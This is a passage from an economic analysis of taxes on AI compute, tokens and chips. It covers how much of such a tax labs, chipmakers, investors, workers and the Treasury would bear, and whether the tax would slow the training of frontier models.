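When labs choose how much to spend on quality, they can respond to a training tax without leaving the market. Each of the three labs could cut its training budget from $3.5 billion to about $2.9 billion, so that its bill including the 20% tax was still $3.5 billion. In the simplest versions of Sutton's model, the labs do this. All three stay in business and the markup doesn't change, but customers get weaker models than they would have without the tax.

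The price per token might even fall. In Hao and Merrill's formula, a smaller model has a lower V, because customers value it less, and a lower 2n/E, because it takes less compute to run. They also assume that each customer needs a minimum quality for a model to be useful. Customers who needed the stronger model would lose all of its benefit, but token price data would show only that AI had become cheaper.

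A lab's sales have to cover its training costs over several generations of models, or investors will stop funding it. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which open-weight models take over routine coding and drafting, and the leading labs recover their development costs from the minority of customers who need the best models. In that scenario, a company that used AI to design new materials would bear much more of a training tax than one that used it to answer emails.

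There is little direct evidence on whether labs recover training costs through prices. Across 18 models, Du found that a 1% higher training cost went with a 0.43% higher price, and interpreted this as partial pass-through. But the models that cost the most to train are usually better and more expensive to run, and either difference would raise their prices even if labs ignored training costs. The estimate is also not statistically significant at the 5% level when the standard errors allow for uneven variation in the data.

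### How much do buyers cut back?

Demirer and colleagues estimated the demand elasticity of just above one using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy tokens from hundreds of AI models through a single account. They compared companies that host the same open-weight model because better models cost more and also attract more use, so comparing different models hides the effect of price.

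They had 32,539 observations, each covering one model at one host on one day. The table shows how the estimated elasticity changes as they control for more differences. It also includes a simpler comparison from *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace.

| Source | What it compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Models of all kinds, with no adjustment for quality | 0.05 to 0.07 |
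| Demirer and colleagues | Open-weight models and hosts on the same date | 0.55 |
| Demirer and colleagues | The same, after removing average differences between models | 1.08 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Changes in one host's price relative to other hosts of the same model | 1.11 |

*State of AI* concludes from its tiny figure that demand hardly responds to price. But its comparison doesn't account for differences between models, and Demirer and colleagues' estimate doubles when they account for them. The figure of 1.11 also includes some response that doesn't come from customers, because OpenRouter's software often picks the host itself, partly on price.

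Demand for AI as a whole is probably less elastic, as explained earlier. Yet an elasticity of 1.11 seems too low for the choice between hosts. By the earlier markup rule, a host facing that elasticity would maximize profit by charging about ten times its costs. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) found that hosts of two open-weight Llama models seemed to charge less than twice what they paid to rent chips. If they set prices to maximize profit, that implies an elasticity above 2. Customers may take weeks or months to change hosts, and a study of daily price changes would miss much of that switching.

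The low markups also mean that compute makes up more than half of these hosts' prices. A 10% tax on inference compute would therefore raise their prices by more than 5% if they passed it all on, and they have little profit to absorb it with. A leading lab whose price was five times its compute cost would need to raise that price by only 2% to cover the tax.

Nobody has a comparable estimate for the leading labs' own models, because a closed model usually costs the same wherever it is sold. Demirer and colleagues did find signs of customer loyalty in 2025. About half of the firms in their Microsoft data used only one model in a given month, and when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it took users mainly from Anthropic's previous model. Customers may have become less loyal since then. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) found that 52% of the American businesses that used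 OpenAI or Anthropic used both. But loyalty matters much less if every lab pays the same tax.

More recent sales figures are hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price per token fell 39% between October and November while paid use grew 79%. Taken at face value, those figures imply an elasticity of about 1.2. But the average also falls when customers move to cheaper models whose prices haven't changed, and AI use was already growing quickly, with total spending up 40% the month before.

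### A year of price cuts

AI prices have recently changed by far more than any proposed tax would change them. Woolf (2026) lists the main changes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. OpenAI announced its small GPT-5.6 Luna model in June 2026 at $1.00 per million input tokens and $6.00 per million output tokens, then cut both prices by 80% at the end of July. Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for the same amounts with Claude Opus 5 in July. By October it charged $4 and $20 for its successor, Opus 5.5, according to CodeReport Global's *LLM API Prices Fell 80%* (2026).

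These cuts came during the memory shortage, so the labs were not setting prices by hardware costs alone. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing on price while each prepares to go public. Woolf also points to an OpenAI chart on which Luna, at its original price, would have compared badly with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheap Chinese model.

Prices can rise too. At the end of November, oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026) listed a plan to double the prices of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon models on December 1, to $4 for input and $20 for output. If an inference tax had started that day, anyone comparing prices before and after would have thought that Google had raised them because of the tax, and by many times its amount.

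Labs seldom change the list price of a model already on sale. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) counted 252 price changes among 374 paid models that month, and only ten of those changes were to closed models. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models usually kept the same price while they were on sale, and that new ones tended to start at about their predecessor's price. A lab might therefore absorb an inference tax for several months and then include it in the price of its next model. If it had planned to charge $4.00 for that model, down from $5.00 for the current one, it might charge $4.10 instead, and customers would never see an increase.

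The lab could also leave its list prices alone and give customers less for their money. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how Anthropic stopped heavy users of other companies' AI agents from running those agents on its flat-rate subscriptions. He also relays a report that Anthropic ends a large customer's discount once the customer reaches the usage limit in its contract. Tighter limits and smaller discounts raise the price customers pay per token, but these increases would not show up in a study of list prices.

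Cheaper open-weight models limit how much the labs can charge. Demirer and colleagues estimate that these models cost roughly 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, but they accounted for only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Many customers evidently value something the tests don't measure, such as reliability or privacy. The Toulouse economists expect customers who value AI highly to stay with the leading labs and those who value it little to leave. They advise labs to cut prices for the customers in between. A lab that owed a tax its open-weight rivals didn't would therefore find it hardest to pass the tax on to those middle customers.

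The design of a token tax could strengthen or weaken this competition. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) lists output prices of $25.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.20 for the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.7. If both sellers passed the tax on, a percentage tax would widen that dollar gap, as with chips, and a fixed tax would not. But a fixed tax of 50 cents per million tokens would make the Chinese model 42% more expensive and Claude only 2% more expensive, so the burden would be greatest for people who use large amounts of cheap AI.

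### Ten cents on a dollar of tokens

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax set as a percentage of what the AI company bills. In their example, a company that bills $1.00 for tokens pays the government 10 cents at a 10% tax rate. Like Korinek and Lockwood, they would exempt tokens that businesses buy. They would also exempt AI companies with revenue below a threshold. Cloud providers would check the token counts, because an AI company could otherwise report too few.

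The example settles who remits the tax but not who bears it, and Irwin and colleagues call for research on how much of it companies would pass on. The answer could range from less than a fifth to the whole tax, depending on the seller:

| Seller of $1.00 of tokens | Customer pays | Government gets | Seller keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host of an open-weight model, with many competitors and no spare profit | $1.10 | 10 cents | $1.00 |
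| Leading lab with the linear demand of the earlier example | $1.02 | 9 cents | 92 cents |
| Leading lab whose customers have the same elasticity at every price | $1.10 | 10 cents | $1.00 |

(The figures in the second row don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

A lab with power over its price would charge customers the same under a 10% token tax as it would if its cost per token rose 10%. If the customer pays P, the lab keeps P ÷ 1.1, so its profit on a token that costs c to produce is (P − 1.1c) ÷ 1.1. Dividing by 1.1 shrinks profit by the same proportion at every price, so it doesn't change which price is most profitable. In the example with linear demand, compute makes up a third of the price, so a 10% rise in that cost is about 3 cents, and the lab passes on half of it. If producing another token cost nothing, the lab would pay the whole tax itself.

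The tax doesn't apply to training runs, but it reduces the profit that pays for them. If all sales by the lab in the first example were taxed, its earnings before training costs would fall from $1.6 billion to $1.38 billion, and it would no longer go ahead with a $1.4 billion run. The loss would be smaller with the business exemption. A company could also avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on its own machines, a loophole that Irwin and colleagues want to close by monitoring the hardware.

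They also compare the token tax with a tax on the number of operations. If a lab finds a way to produce the same text with half the operations, it owes half as much under an operations tax but the same amount under a token tax. They see this as a reason to prefer the token tax, because the text still replaces as much human work as before.

### Would it be like taxing steel?

Many economists object to taxing the compute that businesses use, whoever bears the tax. Their objection draws on a 1971 theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which holds that under certain conditions a government that needs revenue should tax what people consume, not the inputs that companies use to produce it.

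For example, a law firm can review a contract with an AI system for $45 or with a paralegal for $50. A 20% tax on AI raises the price of the AI review to $54, so the firm uses the paralegal. The government collects nothing, and the review costs $5 more than it would have without the tax. A 20% tax on all contract reviews, whether done by AI or by a paralegal, would have raised $9, and the firm would still have used AI.

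Korinek and Lockwood (2026) write in *The future of tax policy* that a compute tax would be like "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". (The article discloses that Korinek holds an unpaid position on an Anthropic advisory council.) Steel went into railways, ships and machines, so a tax on it would have made them all more expensive. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* repeats the comparison. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) adds that higher costs would discourage firms, especially small ones, from adopting AI, and would slow its use in work such as drug development and weather forecasting.

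Albrecht makes the same argument and adds that the waste grows with the square of the tax rate, so doubling the rate roughly quadruples the waste. Because compute is a small part of the economy, a government would need a very high rate to raise a lot of money from it.

The objection that labs would pass the tax on to customers is strongest against a tax on inference, which adds to the cost of each contract review or weather forecast. Albrecht argues that a tax on the chip-hours used to train a model would also raise the cost of every product that relies on the model. That is wrong in the short run if the lab already charges its most profitable price, because a tax on training doesn't change which price is most profitable. A customer such as a drug company could still lose later, but perhaps by getting a weaker model rather than by paying a higher bill.

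Supporters of a compute tax can reply that the theorem assumes using compute does no uncorrected harm to other people. If a steel mill poisons a river and pays nothing for the damage, steel is too cheap, and a tax that reduces output could leave society better off. In their working paper, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing activities that harm others, but they leave the dangers of AI out of their analysis.

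Korinek and Lockwood also discuss work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who find that a government may do better to discourage technologies that replace workers if it is costly to compensate the people who lose, even though production becomes less efficient. A compute tax could discourage these technologies, though it would stop helping once human labor had lost most of its economic value.

Albrecht agrees that a government should tax harm, but he doubts that compute does more harm than good to bystanders. Chipmakers learn from experience how to make better chips, which benefits future buyers, and cheap AI lets other industries invent things that AI companies never thought of. If the good outweighs the harm, the government might do better to subsidize compute than to tax it. He is wary of claims about both benefits and dangers, because people can assert almost any of them without measuring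 it. People who disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe will disagree about the tax even if they all accept the theorem.

The reply also works better the closer a tax comes to covering only the largest training runs. If the danger comes mainly from those runs, a tax on all compute would also raise the price of harmless uses such as fraud checks and weather forecasts.

The theorem also assumes that companies are competitive and earn no large untaxed profits like Nvidia's. Korinek and Lockwood write that taxing chipmakers' monopoly profits would be an efficient way to raise revenue. A tax on chips or chip-hours could take some of those profits, but only to the extent that chipmakers absorbed the tax. Any part passed on to businesses through higher inference prices would still discourage them from using AI.

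## How much would investors, workers and the Treasury bear?

When a company can't raise its prices enough to recover a compute tax, its shareholders bear most of the shortfall. The federal Treasury bears some too, because the company reports less taxable profit. Over many years, part of the shareholders' loss could shift to workers and landowners, though less would shift if the company earns far more than the return its investors require, as Nvidia does.

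### Losing money on a tax that hasn't started

Suppose a share in a chipmaker pays $10 a year, investors expect that to continue indefinitely, and they want a 10% return. The share is worth $100. Congress then passes a tax that will cut the payment to $9 from the third year onward. The price falls at once to about $91.74, because buyers expect the smaller payments.

Someone who buys the share at $91.74 still earns 10% a year after the tax begins. The whole loss falls on whoever held the share when the news came out, an effect economists call capitalization. Selling doesn't avoid the loss, because the buyer pays the lower price.

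Investors also react before a law passes. If they had thought the tax had a 25% chance of passing, the share price would already have fallen to $97.93, and it would fall only another $6.20 after the vote. Anyone who measured only the fall on the day of the vote would miss a quarter of the loss.

In principle, share prices could show who investors think will pay. If Congress unexpectedly taxed new chips, and Nvidia's shares fell while CoreWeave's didn't move, investors would seem to expect Nvidia to absorb the tax. If CoreWeave's shares rose, they might expect it to earn higher rents on the chips it already owns.

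### What share prices did after news of a levy

On August 11, 2025, investors learned that the government would take 15% of H20 and MI308 chip sales to China. Nvidia shares fell by more than 1% and AMD shares by more than 2% before the market opened, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Nvidia, AMD Shares Are Slipping Premarket Today* (2025). SupplyChainBrain reports that later that day AMD was up 2.6% and Nvidia about 0.1%.

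A levy can come with good news for shareholders. Here, paying it let the companies sell in China, and FXEmpire's *Nasdaq 100* noted that 85% of the revenue was better than none. But the analyst Jay Goldberg told SupplyChainBrain that the market had already reacted to the return to China, which both companies had announced earlier. If so, the share price moves on August 11 reflect only the levy, which seems to have worried investors very little. They may have expected Chinese customers to pay it, or expected few sales.

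The levy may also have been too small to show in Nvidia's share price. Fortune (2026) put the company's value at more than $5 trillion in August 2026. A levy that took $1.5 billion a year from Nvidia for 20 years would add up to $30 billion, or less than 0.6% of that value. Large companies' shares often move by more than that for no obvious reason.

The January 2026 tariff is no better as a test. It followed a nine-month investigation, according to Reuters' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some AI chips* (2026), and Trump had announced the 25% charge on H200s a month earlier. Investors could have been disappointed by the tariff or relieved that it exempted most of the chips Americans buy, and share prices show only the net effect.

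On August 27, 2026, Politico reported that the administration was considering much wider tariffs that would cover data-center servers. The plans were at an early stage and could change a lot, according to Slashdot's *US Considers Fresh Round of Tariffs On Semiconductors* (2026). Nvidia had published strong results the evening before, and its shares had already risen 4.1% in after-hours trading, according to CBA Newsroom's *Wall Street steady before Nvidia beats expectations* (2026). On the 27th, Broadcom closed up 4.49% and AMD closed down 0.89%, Webull reports. Both companies rely on factories in Taiwan, so the tariff report can't easily explain why their shares moved in opposite directions.

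A much bigger fall came on November 24, when an index of chip companies dropped by as much as 9% during the morning. *AI Stocks Tumble Again as Trump Readies Sweeping New Tariffs* (Faisal, 2026) links the drop to reports of new duties on 16 economies. But new chip curbs were also reported, and Nvidia had jumped 31.5% the day before on Jensen Huang's return as chief executive. Intel fell by around 5%, even though it makes many of its chips in the United States and might gain from a tariff on its rivals. Investors seem to have been selling chip shares in general more than working out who would pay the tariff.

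Even a one-day fall in share price unaffected by other news would reflect both the tax a company expected to absorb and the profit it expected to lose on cancelled sales. Most of these episodes also provide no evidence about the two largest independent labs, because Anthropic's shares began trading only on November 19 and OpenAI's aren't listed yet.

### Labs that spend more than they earn

If a company with no profit doesn't raise its prices or get a discount from its suppliers, it has to cover the tax with new funding, its existing owners' cash or cuts to other spending. The two labs' latest figures differ widely.

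| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.07 billion | $33.24 billion |
| Operating loss | $20.92 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Net loss | $60.4 billion | $104.0 billion |

The OpenAI figures come from accounts that a journalist made public. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, treats those accounts as reported rather than filed. The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* gives Anthropic's revenue, and Sacra breaks down the company's losses.

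Most of Anthropic's net loss is not a loss of cash. About $94 billion of it reflects changes in the recorded value of financing such as convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. The operating loss is a better guide to whether the business can pay a tax.

Sacra reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, so that spending equaled about 58% of revenue. If that share had held throughout the nine months and Anthropic had borne all of a 10% tax on the spending, the tax would have cost it about $1.9 billion and increased its operating loss from $1.26 billion to roughly $3.2 billion.

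Anthropic could still have paid the tax easily. It received $91.6 billion from its initial public offering (IPO) in November and another $26.0 billion from companies that bought shares alongside the IPO (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company already had $131 billion on hand. Its revenue had reached about $81 billion a year by the end of October. If compute took the same share of that revenue, a 10% tax would be $4.7 billion a year, less than 2% of the share proceeds and existing cash combined.

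OpenAI depends more on outside financing. It lost $1.60 on its operations for every dollar of revenue in 2025, and raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Nvidia, one of its suppliers, plans to provide up to $150 billion for an OpenAI data center in Ohio, according to 证券时报's *深夜跳水，美半导体、存储股集体大跌，发生了什么？* (2026).

New investors wouldn't bear a tax that they knew about when they invested. Suppose a lab is worth $900 billion and needs $100 billion for the next two years. Investors put in $100 billion and get 10% of a company now worth $1 trillion. If a tax will cost the lab $10 billion over those years, the lab has to raise $110 billion. Since $10 billion of that will go to the government, the company is still worth $1 trillion, and the new investors will want 11% of it. The existing owners keep 89%, or $890 billion, so they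 lose the full $10 billion.

If investors won't put in the extra money, the lab must cut $10 billion from something else. It could order fewer chips, hire fewer people or train a smaller model. The existing owners still lose whatever that spending would have earned, and the lab's suppliers lose sales. A lab with large compute commitments may have little it can cut quickly. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, well above the $518 billion that Reuters reported.

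### When suppliers own part of their customer

AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26.0 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its IPO, so most of the companies that could pass a chip tax on to Anthropic own shares in it. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion. The IPO valued Anthropic at over $1.4 trillion, so each owns roughly 7% or more.

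OpenAI has similar ties. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* described a 2025 loop in which Nvidia owned about 7% of CoreWeave and had invested in OpenAI, OpenAI rented compute from CoreWeave, and CoreWeave bought its chips from Nvidia.

To see how this affects a tax, suppose the government charges a chipmaker $1. The chipmaker raises its price by 60 cents, the cloud provider raises its rent by 50 cents, and the lab raises its prices by 20 cents. The chipmaker owns 10% of the cloud provider and 5% of the lab, and the cloud provider owns 20% of the lab. (All these numbers are invented, and they ignore lost sales.)

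| Who | Loss if nobody owned shares in anyone else | Loss with the shareholdings |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's shareholders | 40 cents | 43.1 cents |
| Cloud provider's other shareholders | 10 cents | 14.4 cents |
| Lab's other shareholders | 30 cents | 22.5 cents |
| Lab's customers | 20 cents | 20 cents |

The lab absorbs 30 cents, but 6 cents of that falls on the cloud provider as a part-owner and 1.5 cents on the chipmaker. The cloud provider loses 16 cents in total, and the chipmaker bears a tenth of that loss. The cloud provider seemed to pass on nearly all of its increase, yet its loss is 60% larger than one would estimate from its rental business accounts.

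The larger a cloud provider's stake in a lab, the less it matters which of them pays the tax. A provider that owned the whole lab would gain nothing by charging it more. Amazon owns far less of Anthropic than that. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). If Amazon added a 10% tax to all of that spending and Anthropic absorbed it, the tax would be $11 billion, and Amazon would bear close to $800 million of it through its shares in Anthropic.

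Shareholdings can also change prices. In the earlier example of two monopolists in a row, the chipmaker charged the cloud provider $6, and a $1 tax raised the final price by 25 cents. If the chipmaker owned 20% of the cloud provider, its most profitable price would fall to $5.56, because a high price would hurt its investment. But it would then pass on 56% of the tax instead of 50%, and the final price would rise by 28 cents. Customers would still pay less overall than without the shareholding, but they would bear slightly more of the tax.

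When a supplier buys shares in a lab, the purchase helps pay the lab's tax only if the supplier pays more than the shares are worth. Nvidia and the others paid $83 a share, the same price as the public, so they received shares equal in value to the money they gave Anthropic.

### How much the Treasury gives back

American companies pay 21% federal tax on their profits, and they can normally deduct other taxes as a business cost. If a profitable company absorbs a $1 compute tax, its taxable profit falls by $1 and its income tax falls by 21 cents. Its shareholders lose 79 cents, and the Treasury keeps 79 cents of the dollar it collected.

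The Treasury's share depends on who else pays. If the company passes the whole dollar on to consumers, its profit doesn't change and consumers can't deduct anything, so the Treasury keeps the full dollar. If the buyer is a profitable law firm, the firm can deduct the higher price. If the company passes half the tax on to consumers, they would bear 50 cents, shareholders 39.5 cents and the Treasury 10.5 cents.

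A state tax shifts some money from the federal government to the state. If profitable companies absorbed the full $600 million a year that Virginia's electricity tax can raise, Virginia would keep all of it and the companies would pay $126 million less in federal income tax.

Companies usually deduct a tax on buying chips as part of the chips' cost, so the timing of the deduction matters. The 2025 tax law made bonus depreciation permanent, so companies no longer have to spread the deduction over several years, a treatment called expensing. The table shows what $1 of chip tax would cost a company that couldn't pass any of it on, assuming an 8% return on money.

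| Company | Income tax saved | Cost in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable, deducts the tax at once | 21 cents now | 79 cents |
| Profitable, spreads the deduction over five years | 4.2 cents a year, starting now | 82 cents |
| No taxable profit for five years | 21 cents in five years | 86 cents |
| Never has a taxable profit | Nothing | $1.00 |

A loss-making lab must pay the compute tax now, though it can generally carry its deductions forward to profitable years. The same tax therefore costs an independent lab more than it costs Google or Microsoft. Microsoft earned $133.7 billion in the year to June 2026, according to Fortune.

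Some profitable companies might also have to wait for most of the benefit of another deduction, if their existing deductions already cover nearly all their taxable profit. Ramzanali cites estimates that Alphabet pays an effective federal tax rate of 7.9%, Meta 3.6%, Microsoft 2.4% and Amazon 1.4%.

Expensing also changes which profits the government taxes. Suppose a company buys $100 of chips and saves $21 in tax by deducting them, so the chips cost it $79 after tax. A year later the chips have earned $110 and are worthless. The company pays $23.10 in tax and keeps $86.90, a 10% return on its $79, which is the same return it would have earned with no income tax. The Treasury gave up $21 and got back $23.10 a year later, also a 10% return. If the chips had earned $150, the Treasury would have collected $31.50, which is $8.40 more than a 10% return would have given it.

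Batchelder (2026), in *Expensing—Not Worth the Expense*, criticizes the policy because it in effect exempts normal profits on equipment from tax. If the company also borrows the money and deducts the interest, she adds, an investment that loses money before tax can make money after tax. The Tax Foundation replies that companies have always been able to deduct wages in full, but lost part of the value of the deduction for equipment when they had to spread it out over time.

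Thomas Brosy and Elena Patel estimate that investment in computer equipment faces an effective tax rate of negative 46%, a figure discussed in Pomerleau (2026), *What a Negative 46 Percent Tax Rate Means (And Does Not Mean)*. By the usual definition, an investment that earned 5% before tax would give investors 7.3% after tax. The rate applies to investments that barely break even, so it doesn't mean that Amazon gets back 46% of its profits. If the estimate is roughly right, a modest tax on new chips would at first only offset a subsidy.

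These deductions also reduce the revenue that sponsors can promise. Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* cites an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year. A 2% tax on all of it would raise $28 billion if nobody changed their plans. If profitable companies absorbed the tax and deducted it, the government would net only about $22 billion.

### Would workers pay in the end?

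In 1962 the economist Arnold Harberger modeled a tax on capital in one part of the economy. Investors move their money to the untaxed part until after-tax returns are equal again, so owners of capital everywhere earn less. His model assumed a fixed amount of capital that couldn't leave the country. When later economists, including Harberger himself, assumed that capital could leave, they found that the burden fell mainly on workers and landowners.

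Suppose a company is choosing where to put a data center. It needs $10 million a year to give its investors the return they could get elsewhere. It can sell computing time for $30 million a year at a price set by the world market, which leaves $20 million for local land, workers and power. If the local government adds a $1 million tax, the company will build there only if those local costs fall to $19 million. Its investors still get their $10 million, so the whole tax falls on the local landowners, workers and power suppliers, who can't move.

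Studies of real taxes find a more even split. Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Owen Zidar used changes in American states' corporate taxes to estimate in 2016 that company owners bore about 40% of the burden, workers 30% to 35%, and landowners 25% to 30%. Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch found in 2018 that workers bore about half of German towns' tax on business profits. Both studies cover local taxes on ordinary companies, which can move more easily than a whole country's AI industry.

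Albrecht uses this argument against compute taxes. He treats data centers as capital that investors can easily build elsewhere or not build at all, so he expects the tax to reach workers through lower wages. He thinks AI makes this worse for workers by making capital more mobile and better at replacing them. Michel likewise expects AI taxes to reduce domestic investment and leave fewer Americans working with the new tools.

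Taxing machines that replace workers can lower average wages. In a competitive industry, the price of a product just covers wages and the cost of capital, so if a tax raises the cost of capital and the price can't rise, average wages have to fall. Individual workers can still gain. A paralegal whose firm decides against using AI might earn more, while an engineer whose work depends on cheap compute might earn less.

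The argument assumes that investors earn only a normal return, one just high enough to keep them investing. Much of the return in AI is far above that. Fortune's figures imply that Nvidia kept 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit in its last financial year, after all its costs and taxes, and that Alphabet kept 33 cents. If investors would have been content with 10% and are earning 30%, a tax that reduces their return to 28% gives them no reason to leave. They would bear the tax, and wages wouldn't change. (Many employees of AI companies receive part of their pay in shares, so they would bear some of it as owners.)

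This reply is convincing for a worldwide tax on chips but much weaker for a local tax on data centers. Nvidia has no reason to cut its prices for Virginia when it can sell the same chips in Ohio. Data center builders often earn much thinner margins than Nvidia, and they can build their next one in another state. Virginia's landowners and construction workers could therefore bear part of its electricity tax, although the state's larger sales-tax exemption still gives companies a reason to build there.

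Some of today's high profits are also the reward for investments that could have failed. If investors expect governments to tax successful investments without compensating them for failed ones, they will put less money into future risky projects, and some of the burden could still reach workers.

A tax on profits can target high returns more precisely than a tax on chip-hours, under which a struggling neo-cloud pays the same hourly rate as Google. Gale, Looney and Patel propose letting companies deduct all investment immediately while ending the deduction for interest. In the chip example, such a tax took nothing, in present value, from an investment that earned 10%, and took a share of any return above that.

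## Does passing the tax on weaken it as a brake on training?

It depends on who passes the tax to whom. If chipmakers and cloud providers pass it on to an AI lab, each chip-hour of training costs the lab more, which gives it a reason to train with less compute. If they absorb the tax, the government still collects revenue, but training continues as before. Critics who say that companies will "just pass it on" usually mean that labs will raise their own prices and leave customers to pay. That can weaken the brake but doesn't remove it, because charging customers more doesn't make the next chip-hour of training any cheaper for the lab.

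### A tax that never reaches the lab

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on training and rents chips at $4 an hour. The government charges a 25% tax of $1 per chip-hour, and the lab's investors refuse to increase its budget.

| Share of the tax that reaches the lab | Lab pays per chip-hour | Training compute, compared with no tax | Government collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.00 | 100% | $2.50 billion |
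| A third | $4.33 | 92% | $2.31 billion |
| All | $5.00 | 80% | $2.00 billion |

The top row is better for raising revenue, and the bottom row is better for reducing training. This makes it hard to combine the goal of slowing AI with the promise that the richest companies will pay. Nvidia is better able to pay than almost anyone, but if Nvidia bears the whole tax, the labs train as much as they would have without it.

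Gordon and Patel argue that any AI tax faces a conflict between slowing AI and raising money, because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue can probably do little to slow AI down. The table supports them on who should bear the tax, but less on how high it should be. If the tax were $4 an hour and all of it was passed on to the lab, the lab would train half as much and the government would collect $5 billion, so a higher rate would both slow training more and raise more money.

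Chip supply changes slowly, so the outcome of a uniform tax would probably be close to the top row at first and move toward the bottom row over several years.

### How much less would a lab train?

A lab with a fixed budget buys whatever the money will cover. A lab could also weigh what a training run will earn against what it costs. Let C be the amount of training compute, and suppose that the lab expects the finished model to earn the following amount before training costs:

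**payoff = A × C^a**

A is the size of the opportunity. The exponent a is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how quickly the returns diminish. When a is 0.5, doubling the compute raises the payoff by 41%, and when a is 0.1, doubling it raises the payoff by only 7%. The lab does best by adding compute until the last unit earns exactly what it costs. At a price of p per unit, that happens when:

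**C = (a × A ÷ p)^(1 ÷ (1 − a))**

For example, let a be 0.5 and A be 8, with payoffs in billions of dollars and compute at $1 billion a unit. The lab buys 16 units, earns $32 billion and keeps $16 billion after paying for the compute. If the price rises to $1.25 billion, the lab does best with 10.24 units, or 64% as many. It then earns $25.6 billion, spends $12.8 billion and keeps $12.8 billion.

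The outer exponent, 1 ÷ (1 − a), is the lab's demand elasticity. It is about 1.1 when a is 0.1 and 2 when a is 0.5. The next table shows how much training compute is left after a 25% tax.

| Share of the tax that reaches the lab | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 91% | 85% | 92% |
| Two-thirds | 84% | 73% | 86% |
| All | 78% | 64% | 80% |

A lab that weighs payoffs always cuts more than a lab with a fixed budget. Both get less compute for each dollar, but the lab that weighs payoffs also spends less, because some of the compute it used to buy isn't worth the new price. For a lab with an a of 0.5, the tax raises the most money when it doubles the price of compute. Any higher rate slows training further but brings in less, which is the conflict that Gordon and Patel describe.

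Nobody knows the right value of *a*. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a reason to think it is low. It compares a developer whose training compute grows 3.6-fold every year with one that spends a constant $1,000. The bigger spender's model pulls ahead at predicting text, but the gap later narrows because additional compute improves predictions less and less. But customers don't pay for prediction scores, and if most of them want the best model available, a small improvement could be worth billions of dollars to the lab that achieves it. In that case, *a* would be much higher.

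*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which lists the data economists would need to model AI that improves itself, treats the link between compute and capability as unsettled. It notes that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce. Even good data on capability would not show how much a more capable model earns.

In the model, the most profitable amount to spend on compute is a times the payoff, so a lab's spending gives a rough check on a. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025. If that was the most profitable amount, Anthropic expected its models to earn $8.2 billion before training costs when a is 0.5, or $41 billion when a is 0.1. Either could be true of a fast-growing company, since a model trained in 2025 may earn money for years and also help the lab build the next one.

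The model also assumes that the lab can still reduce the quantity being taxed, which Faivre and Cen write should be true of any tax meant to change behavior. A lab that has contracted to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it can't save much by training less, unless the tax applies only to the hours the chips actually run. Otherwise, the cuts in the table would have to wait until the lab negotiated its next contract.

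### Can labs treat the tax as a fee?

Many people suspect that AI companies would pay a compute tax, pass the cost on and change nothing. Faivre and Cen include this among the objections to AI taxes. Because a tax puts a price on a harmful activity without forbidding it, a company can treat the tax as a fee and continue as long as that is profitable. It may even come to see the payment as a moral license. Faivre and Cen consider this especially worrying when the harm is irreversible, and give unsafe AI development as an example.

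This view is most convincing when every lab pays the tax and customers can't buy elsewhere. In the earlier example, three labs shared $36 billion of customer spending and earned $4 billion each before training costs. If a 20% tax on inference compute leads all three to raise their prices by 20%, customers spend the same $36 billion on fewer tokens, and each lab still earns $4 billion, so it has as much money for training as before.

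Faivre and Cen answer that a corrective tax often works by raising prices. A company that faces such a tax can do less of the taxed activity, switch to something less harmful, or raise its prices. Raising prices also reduces the activity, because customers buy less when prices go up. In the three-lab example, customers buy about 17% fewer tokens, which would be a good result if the goal were to reduce inference.

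A 17% fall in tokens sold would not yet satisfy someone worried about training, because it doesn't mean a 17% fall in training, and in this example the labs' profits give them no reason to train less. Faivre and Cen similarly recommend taxing close to the customer when harm grows with use and customers have better alternatives, but taxing the activity directly and close to its source when the harm arises in production, especially if it is hard to reverse. One of their examples of a harm tied to production is "the mere fact that a large model is being trained".

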